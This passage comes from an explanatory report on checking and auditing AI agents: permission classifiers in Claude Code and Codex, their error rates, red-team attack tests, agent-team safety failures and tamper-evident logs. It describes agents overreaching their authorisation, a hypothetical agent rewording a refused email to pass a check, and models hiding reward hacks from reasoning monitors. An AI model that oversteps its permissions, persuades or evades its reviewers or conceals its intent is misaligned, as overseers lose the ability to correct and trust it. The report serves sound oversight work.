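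The second tier lets edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because programmers keep earlier versions and can compare them. But in a newsroom where saving a file publishes it, the same tier would let an agent publish without any check.

Everything else is in the third tier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and starting a subagent (a second agent that takes over part of the task). The classifier examines a subagent's assignment before the subagent starts, because from then on the assignment looks like an instruction from the user. It examines the subagent's actions again at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

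### Authorised, or merely useful

Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. In one case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it was trying to help.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to stop this kind of overreach, along with honest mistakes about how much an action will affect. The classifier should block a dangerous action whatever the cause, including when the agent has been hijacked or is pursuing a goal of its own.

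The classifier is instructed to distinguish what the user authorised from what merely serves the user's goal. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up branches (parallel versions of a program's code) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The classifier also treats "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to act.

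The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, on things such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logs. It then looks for a listed exception, and finally checks whether the user's own words cover the action. It has to judge what a command would do rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes and runs a program, the program's contents count.

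A case from inside Anthropic shows why usefulness is a poor test of whether an action should be allowed. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The role would have worked, but auto mode blocked it because nobody had asked for that much access.

### Leaving out the agent's explanations

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions from the session. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. This goes a step beyond the role separation that Lovén and colleagues propose, because it also withholds the agent's justifications from the classifier.

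Anthropic also removes the results of actions from the classifier's input, because an attacker can plant instructions in web pages and files. The classifier often doesn't need these results. If an agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can refuse without knowing what prompted the attempt, because the user never asked for it. A separate scan examines the results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

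These choices came partly from tests. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's prose and the results as well, it caught less overreach, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced the decision. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The classifier can't tell where a detail came from, such as whether an agent proposing to cancel job abc123 found that ID in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback for a coding agent, but it would be a serious gap for the refund agent. A classifier with the same inputs would see an email telling a customer that her warranty expired in March, but not the account record that shows otherwise.

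### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how much each stage contributes.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
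|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 0.4 per cent is fairly precise, at least for Anthropic's staff, who produced all 10,000 actions. The 17 per cent is much less precise because it is based on only 52 cases, 9 of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. They leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch as well.

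In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated a related approval as consent to the action. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history. Or the user approved something similar an hour earlier. The classifier finds words that resemble permission but doesn't check whether they cover this action and its consequences. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to correct this, but every change made the results worse overall.

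People also mistake each other's general instructions for approval of specific actions. In a hospital, it would be a bad mistake to treat a doctor's instruction to "sort out her pain relief" as approval of a particular dose of morphine.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier blocks about 40 harmless actions and about 8 dangerous ones, and misses one or two. If its misses are independent, it has about a 16 per cent chance of blocking all ten.

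The rate of ten in 10,000 is invented but probably reasonable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation in which two models each continued 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious overreach in 73 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, or roughly 13 and 6 in every 10,000. A task can include many actions, so the rate per action would be lower. If fewer actions are dangerous, there are fewer misses but still 40 needless blocks.

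Five out of six blocks in the example are therefore mistakes. An employee who received all of them would soon stop taking them seriously. Auto mode avoids this by returning each block to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so most mistaken blocks require only one more attempt and never reach the user. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends.

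If the classifier needlessly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, an agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to be blocked 20 times, and it would almost never be blocked three times in a row by chance. Three blocks in a row usually mean either that the agent keeps trying to get something it shouldn't have or that the classifier keeps refusing the same legitimate step. Either way, it makes sense to involve a person.

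A deployer that can't accept missing one or two dangerous actions could have an employee review every action that the first stage flags and the second releases. In the example, that means about 810 harmless actions and one dangerous one. At two minutes each, the review would take 27 hours and cost $675 at $25 an hour, and the employee might still miss the dangerous action. A software team is unlikely to pay that, but a clinic might if the action were a wrong dose and the reviewer could see enough to recognise it.

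### Later changes and outside tests

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to keep using auto mode in isolated environments. By August the company trusted it enough to make it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on, pending notice to their administrators.

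In between, Anthropic made the check stricter. Sending code or secrets to an outside party is now a hard denial, which the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for it or gave a vague approval earlier in the session. A user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

The system also gives the classifier more facts. Before the agent uploads code, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the system gives the classifier details of that work. This partly reverses the decision to show the classifier so little, but the new information comes from the system, not from the agent's description.

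Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, so the ones Anthropic never saw are a fairer test. On those, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2 per cent of what the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12 per cent of these unseen attacks, the new one would miss close to 8 per cent.

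Auto mode's miss rate was 17 per cent on real overreach, 7 per cent on Apollo's attacks, and 11 per cent on the commands in the comparison with human testers. A deployer should look for the test that most resembles its own work, but most credibility-sensitive settings have no such test yet. All these figures come from coding, although the October rollout made auto mode available to people who use Claude for other things.

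Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent check, Auto-review. This difference is little help in comparing the two checks, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without auto mode, which left it almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with no check, so Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks. The test used versions from mid-July, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

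### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, where the operating system restricts what a program can reach. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access and can usually change files only in its current workspace. It has to ask for any further access. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of a person.

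Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

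| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Anything beyond safe tools and edits inside the project | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus relevant results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning |
| When the agent has to stop | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
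| Needless blocks | 0.4% of real actions | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Missed overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row doesn't show that Auto-review misses less, because Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases, which may be more obvious than real ones. They did so because OpenAI's real traffic contains few dangerous cases. The needless blocks are just as hard to compare, since OpenAI counts only requests that reached the reviewer.

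The two companies made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer can see tool results and run its own read-only checks, according to the *Auto-review* documentation. It could open the customer's account and find the correct warranty date, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same cases, so it is hard to say which design has the bigger drawback.

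OpenAI also limits what a user can override. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer then checks the attempt again and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Since July, OpenAI has changed Auto-review repeatedly. A release on 5 August introduced "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models" (quoted in Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime*). Two days later, OpenAI added an option to hand approvals to the reviewer with a single command-line setting (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). The November release notes mention command rules that require fresh human approval and further changes to the reviewer (Releasebot, 2026, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*). An error rate measured in April may therefore not describe the version a company installs in December.

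A block also has to change what the agent does next. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after a denial. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to respect the denial in 5 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't prove the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

Real accidents also provide weak evidence. In July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. Because both protections were off in those cases, the reports don't show which one would have prevented the deletions.

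### Do agents that check agents share blind spots?

Let m be the miss rate of one check and o the share of its misses that a second check also misses. The share of dangerous actions that gets past both is then

m × o

If each check misses 17 per cent of the actions it should block and their misses are unrelated, about 3 per cent of those actions get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 17 per cent still get through, and the second check adds needless blocks of its own.

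The same calculation applies to an agent and its reviewer, and there is reason to expect overlap. Auto mode launched for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, and its classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, so in some sessions the same model proposed actions and judged them. When Kaddour and colleagues had one copy of a model inspect another copy's programs, it rated them far too highly.

OpenAI's results with newer models fit this worry but don't prove it. *GPT-6 Astra* gives the share of bad outcomes in computer tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour. Auto-review cut that share from 22.0 to 4.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of about four-fifths, but only from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent for Astra, a reduction of a quarter. Perhaps the few mistakes a careful agent still makes are ones its reviewer would also accept. But the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, and with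 rates this low the difference for Astra could be chance.

Neither check protects much against an agent that deliberately hides its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't meant to stop one, since such an agent could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI has since added monitors that examine the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these monitors can pause a task and may then ask the user to review the action. One weakness is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

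Agents can also fail to catch problems for reasons other than blind spots. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to ensure that at least 95 per cent of cases received treatment, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

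No agent could meet both goals, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even treating 27 of those 28 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, knowing that a missed case was fatal.

Teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a deployer can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable the model is.

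Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to fix the teams by assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having the programmers review one another, or having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished software and could change anyone's files. Across all the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points over an ordinary team. Having the manager also write down the safety requirements at the start raised it by 32 points. This combination was the most reliable on both programming tasks.

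The researchers used another model to read the agents' transcripts and find out why. Agents in ordinary teams kept to their own assignments. They were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, or to attempt a repair if they found harm. Those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

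Mutual critique failed largely because no agent was in charge of the whole. A shared blind spot can't explain the failure, because the safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, and that model could identify the danger when it worked alone or was responsible for the outcome.

Auto mode's classifier, like the safety lead, has one job and the power to enforce its decisions. But it judges one action at a time, whereas the lead tested the finished product. Suppose the shop splits its work between a refund agent and an email agent. The refund agent correctly pays the customer $180, but the email agent, working from an older note, tells her that the shop has refused her claim. Each action might pass on its own, so a person or program must be responsible for comparing the two. The study used only Claude models and goals that conflicted by design, so teams with other models or easier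 jobs may behave differently.

### What to keep for a person

Anthropic calls auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but says the switch is "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. It advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Codex's command rules are one way to enforce this, since a rule can require a person's approval however confident the reviewing model is.

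The shop could build a similar check for its emails, with two changes. First, permission would have to come from the shop's own policy. Claude Code treats the user's words as permission, but a customer who emails the shop may be a thief, so the checker should treat her message only as a claim. Second, the checker would need the account record, which the gateway should supply directly so that the agent can't alter it.

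Suppose the agent writes 60 emails a day in its own words, one in 100 is misleading, and the checker holds back a fifth of all emails for the employee to read. Over 100 days she reads 1,200 emails instead of 6,000, which saves 160 hours, or $4,000. If the checker misses 17 per cent of the 60 misleading emails, about ten reach customers. If she catches every misleading email she reads, the checker saves money as long as each one that reaches a customer costs the shop less than about $390. If she misses half of those she reads, about 30 reach customers without the checker and about 35 with it, and the threshold rises to about $780. But the 17 per cent comes from coding commands, so the shop would need to measure its own rate before relying on either calculation.

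## Can the record show what happened and who is answerable?

The shop needs a record that lets it find and count the misleading emails that reach its customers. Suppose a customer complains that the shop refused to repair her boots, saying the warranty had ended when it had three months left. Somebody has to find out what the agent wrote, whether it broke a rule, and who must answer for it.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that most deployed agents leave too little evidence to answer such questions with confidence. They call an agent system auditable if its records are good enough to determine whether it followed a policy and, if it didn't, who was responsible. They argue that nobody can be accountable for what an agent does unless the system is auditable.

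### Five requirements and one email

In their scheme, a sound audit ends in a verdict on what the agent did and in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and how far to trust the evidence. Each part of the verdict requires something different from the record.

The auditor first has to establish what the agent did, and a log that records the time of an email but not its text is little help. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and how much of the information needed to reconstruct each one is kept. If an auditor needs five facts to reconstruct an email (sender, recipient, text, time and result), a log that records every email but keeps only the time scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 20 per cent on the second.

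The record also has to cover the whole run, including refusals, retries and approvals. Suppose the agent's first draft said the warranty ended on 3 March 2026. The policy engine refused it because any date in an email must match the account record, which gave the year as 2027. The agent then wrote that the warranty "has ended", with no date, and the engine allowed it. An auditor who saw only the final email would take it for a simple mistake, but if she also saw the refusal, she would know that the agent had reworded a false statement until it passed.

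A policy is checkable if an auditor or a program can tell from the record whether it was followed. Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve the next version of any email the engine has refused. The auditor then needs to know about the refusal and any approval.

Several agents and people often share responsibility. If the shop splits the work between a refund agent and an email agent, the wrong year may have come from the refund agent's note. A log that covers only the email agent would not trace the error back to that note. Even a good log can show that the email agent had read the note without showing that the note caused the false sentence.

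Finally, the auditor has to be able to trust the record. A shop that has just received a complaint has a motive to alter the record.

### A sample entry

An entry for the second email might look like this:

```
entry:           48,213
time:            1 December 2026, 14:02:07
run:             7731, action 5
action:          send email
recipient:       address on file, customer 2209
text:            "Your warranty has ended, so we can't repair
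                 your boots."
acting for:      customer request 5518 > refund agent > email agent
had read:        refund agent's note (action 2):
                 "warranty ended 3 March 2026"
account record:  warranty ends 3 March 2027
earlier refusal: action 4, date did not match account record
decision:        allow (no date to check)
approval:        none
rules:           version 12, owner: customer-service manager
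software:        model version 6.1, instructions version 31
result:          mail server accepted the message
previous hash:   9f2c...
hash:            41ab...
signature:       gateway key
```

The auditor can see from this record that the wrong year started with the refund agent, and that the email went out without the approval that shop policy required. Version 12 of the engine's rules didn't enforce that policy, so the manager who owns the rules has to explain why. If a field were removed from the record, the auditor couldn't answer part of the complaint.

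| Field removed | Requirement that fails | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Recoverable actions | What the shop told the customer |
| Earlier refusal | Coverage of the whole run | Whether the agent reworded a refused email |
| Approval | Checkable policies | Whether an employee approved the second version |
| Acting for, had read | Attributable responsibility | Where the wrong year came from |
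| Hashes and signature | Evidence integrity | Whether someone changed the entry after the complaint |

If an employee had approved the email, the entry would also need to store what her screen displayed and how long she looked at it. Otherwise, people reading the log could blame her for something she had no chance to notice, a problem Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

A log can also protect people from false blame or expose a false denial. A trustworthy record of the operator's instructions could have shown whether the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh acted on its own, but the operator was anonymous and had little reason to keep one.

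### Why one missing field is enough

For any policy that a program can check, Nian and colleagues allow three results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record can't decide. Let F be the set of fields that the policy needs and R the set of fields in the record about the relevant actions. An auditor can reach a decision only if

F ⊆ R

which means that every field in F is also in R. The approval policy needs the earlier refusal and the approval. If the recorder never stores approvals, the policy is undecidable for every reworded email. At 400 emails a day, the shop would collect 146,000 entries a year and still be unable to say whether an employee had approved a single one of the reworded ones.

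Nian and colleagues admit that this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from what "needs" means. In practice, a policy sometimes needs fewer fields than its wording suggests. For example, a $600 refund breaks the shop's $500 ceiling whatever the customer originally paid. The shop should list the fields each policy needs before the agent starts work, because nobody can reliably add a missing field a year later.

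The shop should also count undecidable cases separately. If the log had no approval field, a weekly report that listed only proven violations would show a misleading zero. An empty approval field can also be ambiguous, because either nobody approved the email or the recorder failed to note the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

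The framework covers only policies that can be tested mechanically, so a person still has to judge whether an email misleads a customer, however complete the log is.

### Making changes visible

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is kept in append-only storage, which allows new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be deleted or reordered. This prevents some tampering, but outsiders have to rely on the operator's assurance that the storage works that way.

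A hash chain, level 2, lets people detect a change from the entries themselves, because altering even one character of an entry gives it a different hash, or fingerprint. The recorder computes each new hash (H below) from the new entry and the hash before it:

```
hash 1 = H(entry 1)
hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)
```

Suppose an employee changes a refund in entry 2 from $480 to $180. The entry no longer matches hash 2. If she replaces hash 2 as well, hash 3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

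She could, however, recompute every later hash, which takes a computer very little time, or delete a whole day and rebuild the chain without it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026), an article about an open-source logging tool, explains that closing this gap takes a witness outside the operator's control. The witness regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the shop sends both every midnight, it can still rewrite that afternoon's entries before midnight, but any later change to them will conflict with the witness's copy.

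Digital signatures bring a log to level 3. The recorder signs each entry, or each batch, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. A customer's lawyer could therefore check an entry without relying on the shop's software. The agent must not have access to the private key. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), written by the developer of a signing tool, makes the same point. But if the shop holds the key, it can sign a rewritten log, so it still needs the witness. Signing an old log after a complaint arrives protects it only against later changes.

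None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If the agent falsely claims that a customer agreed to a partial refund and the recorder copies that claim, the signature will still be valid. The shop should take each fact from the system closest to the event, such as the payment processor for the refund amount.

These methods also don't prove that every action has an entry. A witness can catch somebody deleting Tuesday's entries on Wednesday, but not a refund that never entered the log. The shop can look for missing refunds by comparing its log with the processor's statement. If the statement lists 401 refunds and the log lists 400, a person or a program issued a refund without logging it.

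### How close current systems come

Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which their scanner rated critical. In 64 per cent of the 617, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. They argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

This is indirect evidence, because they counted security flaws rather than missing log fields. The count may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings and classified 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the other projects may have a lower false-alarm rate. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protect their records with cryptography or make tampering evident, which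 is a better indication of the gap.

Checking and recording each action seems to add little delay. Aegis, a program that checks each action before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of actions. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. For the shop's 1,200 daily actions, the delay comes to about ten seconds a day. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set that the researchers had chosen, along with six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because six is a small number, but at 1.2 per cent the shop would have about 14 needless blocks a day. Aegis identifies the agent that acted but not the full chain of agents and people behind it, so it would not have traced the wrong year in the warranty email.

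The third test examined whether text could be traced to the right agent when logs were missing. The researchers had each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text correctly. Under a harsher test with all identifying information removed, that fell to between 22 and 24 per cent, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for other methods. Results at that level are useful as a lead, but far too unreliable to blame anyone. The method also requires a deployer to install the patterns beforehand, and it can't recover an approval that nobody stored.

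Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three tests used their own tools and that none followed a complete audit from complaint to verdict. Their results make a good case that signed logs are practical for deployers, but they don't show how often such a log would settle a real dispute.

Commercial pressure may do more than research to spread tamper-evident logging. Brian Kuan, who wrote the tool that Help Net Security describes, reports that the AIUC-1 standard now requires tamper-evident logs and that insurers have begun to ask about them. He has an interest in that demand because he intends to sell a witness service. He says most of the tool's current users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

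### Is written reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists that reasoning among the things to log. It could be very useful to an auditor. If the email agent had written "the record gives 2027, but leaving out the date will get this past the check", the auditor would need little else.

Training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that the share of reward hacks the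 model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and produced no released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already found that penalising "bad thoughts" taught models to hide their intent and didn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

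Google avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors for this reason, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. That removes one reason for models to leave things out of their reasoning, but they can also do so without such a penalty. In an Anthropic study from April 2025, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but they can also be better at controlling what they write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions to alter its reasoning much more often than its predecessors did, and that it wrote no reasoning at all in some successful simulated attacks.

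Reading an agent's reasoning can make a reviewer miss more violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. As Exame points out, OpenAI's account includes neither the number of records nor an explanation, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped. The reviewer may have been persuaded by a plausible justification. Anthropic withheld the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier because of the same risk.

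An auditor should therefore treat reasoning that describes a plan to get round a rule as good grounds for an investigation, but treat the absence of such a plan as only weak evidence of innocence. The shop can store the reasoning in a separate field and have reviewers judge the actions before reading it.

### What a 5 per cent sample misses

Since a person has to look for misleading emails, most deployers will pay to check only a sample. If the sample contains a share f of all cases, chosen at random, the chance that it misses all of k violations is approximately

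(1 − f)^k

Suppose the shop sends 12,000 emails in a month and 10 of them are misleading. A reviewer who checks a 5 per cent sample reads 600 emails, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. She has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten, or 78 per cent if she recognises only half of the misleading emails she reads. Even if she recognised every one she read, she would need to read about 26 per cent of the emails to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would take more than 100 hours.

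Small samples are much better at catching common faults. If an update made one email in 20 misleading, the shop would send 20 bad emails a day. A 5 per cent sample would have a 36 per cent chance of missing them all on the first day, but a less than 5 per cent chance of missing them all for three days in a row.

The shop can also read more of the emails where mistakes are likely. Of the 400 it sends each day, 340 are fixed messages and 60 are free-form emails in the agent's own words. Suppose 8 of the month's 10 misleading emails are free-form. If the reader checks 18 free-form emails and 2 fixed messages a day, she still works 20 hours a month, but the chance of missing all ten falls from 60 per cent to about 6 per cent.

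She should still sample some of the fixed messages, because a fault in the template could produce a wrong refund amount, and nobody would find it if she never read any. The shop also has to correct for the weighting when it estimates its overall error rate. She reads 18 in 60 free-form emails, so each error she finds there stands for about three, but each error among the fixed messages stands for 170. A single bad fixed message would therefore change the estimate greatly, and it would be sensible to read more of them before drawing any conclusion.

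Someone other than the agent should draw the sample, after the emails have gone out. If the agent could tell which emails a person would read, it might take more care with those than with the rest, either deliberately or because of its training.

### Who reads the log, and how soon

In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. A person reading one action a minute would need about 37 eight-hour working days to read them all. According to Kuan, Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct the agent's actions by hand and could retrieve only some of its logs.

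The shop has a milder version of the problem. Reading its 1,200 daily entries at one a minute would take 20 hours, so software has to read them first. It tests every entry against the mechanical rules and alerts a person to violations, undecidable cases and gaps in the chain. Nian and colleagues use the term "audit detection latency" for the delay between a violation and the moment someone can establish it. An automatic check can reduce this delay to seconds for a missing approval, but for a misleading email it lasts until someone reads the email or the customer complains.

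Who reads the log also matters. The manager who owns the rules understands them best, but she has a reason to overlook a violation that version 12 should have prevented. A second employee could read the random sample, and the manager could investigate what that employee finds. If customers or patients have to rely on the result, an outsider should be able to check the log too. Kuan argues that a company that hands over its own logs and asks for trust breaks the oldest rule in assurance. That is a fair objection to treating the logs as proof, but an unsigned log can still help an honest company find its own mistakes.

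### Privacy and the evidence that remains

A log complete enough for an audit contains a lot of private information. The customer's message may mention an illness or a death, and in a clinic nearly every entry would be sensitive. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such records can conflict with the European data-protection principle that organisations keep no more personal data than they need, but they don't establish which methods would resolve the conflict.

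Kuan's tool logs a hash of each action's details and a redacted summary, never the raw details. If the customer still has the email, the auditor can hash that copy to confirm it is the one the agent sent. But if no copy survives, nobody can recover the text from the hash. The redaction matches common formats of secrets and personal data, so it would probably remove a card number but leave a sentence about the customer's late husband.

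Hashing makes deletion easier because the shop can keep an email's text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The shop can then delete the text without breaking the chain, but no one can check afterward whether that email complied with a policy that depends on its wording. The shop could run its mechanical checks before deleting the text and store the results, but a later auditor would have to trust those results without being able to repeat the checks.

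A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, restrict who can open it, and log each access. A shop might need the text for three months. A clinic may need it for years, because the effects of a wrong dose can take that long to appear, and should expect to pay for much tighter security.

### When the harm has already happened

A common objection to retrospective review is that it comes too late for a customer who has already thrown her boots away. Nian and colleagues answer that blocking and auditing serve different purposes, since even an action that a check allowed needs a trace, and a human override needs a recorded source. That is true, but retrospective review still comes too late to protect the first person harmed.

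The audit can still help later customers. Suppose the wording that the engine missed misleads five customers a day. A shop that finds the fault after one day has misled five people, while one that reads its log every two weeks may have misled 70. If the log shows who received which text, the shop can also write to everyone affected, some of whom may still have their boots. Otherwise, it would have to send a general apology or wait for complaints.

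A deployer can make some mistakes preventable by delaying their effect. The shop could hold each free-form email for an hour while software tests it and an employee reads any that the software flags. The customer waits slightly longer, and the shop can cancel a bad email before she sees it. A newspaper could do the same with an article that isn't urgent. But the delay only helps if a person or a check can recognise the error in that time.

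If an agent gets an urgent drug dose wrong or wrongly accuses a named person in a post, the record can help establish who was at fault and prevent the same mistake from affecting others. But the record does not justify letting the agent act first if the check before the action is weak.

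## How much evidence should come before review is withdrawn?

Suppose an employee at the shop approves every refund for a month and finds nothing wrong. The shop will eventually want to stop paying for those approvals, and someone has to decide when. Utah tried to decide in advance. In an October 2025 contract, the state allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions, with doctors approving each renewal at first and later checking only a sample.

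### Utah's three phases

Doctronic, the company that runs the system, needed the contract because Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a renewal. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has been signed by all parties despite the word "Draft" in its title, the state's licensing division takes no action for 12 months against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. The division also takes no action against any doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The waiver covers only renewals, and injured patients can still sue.

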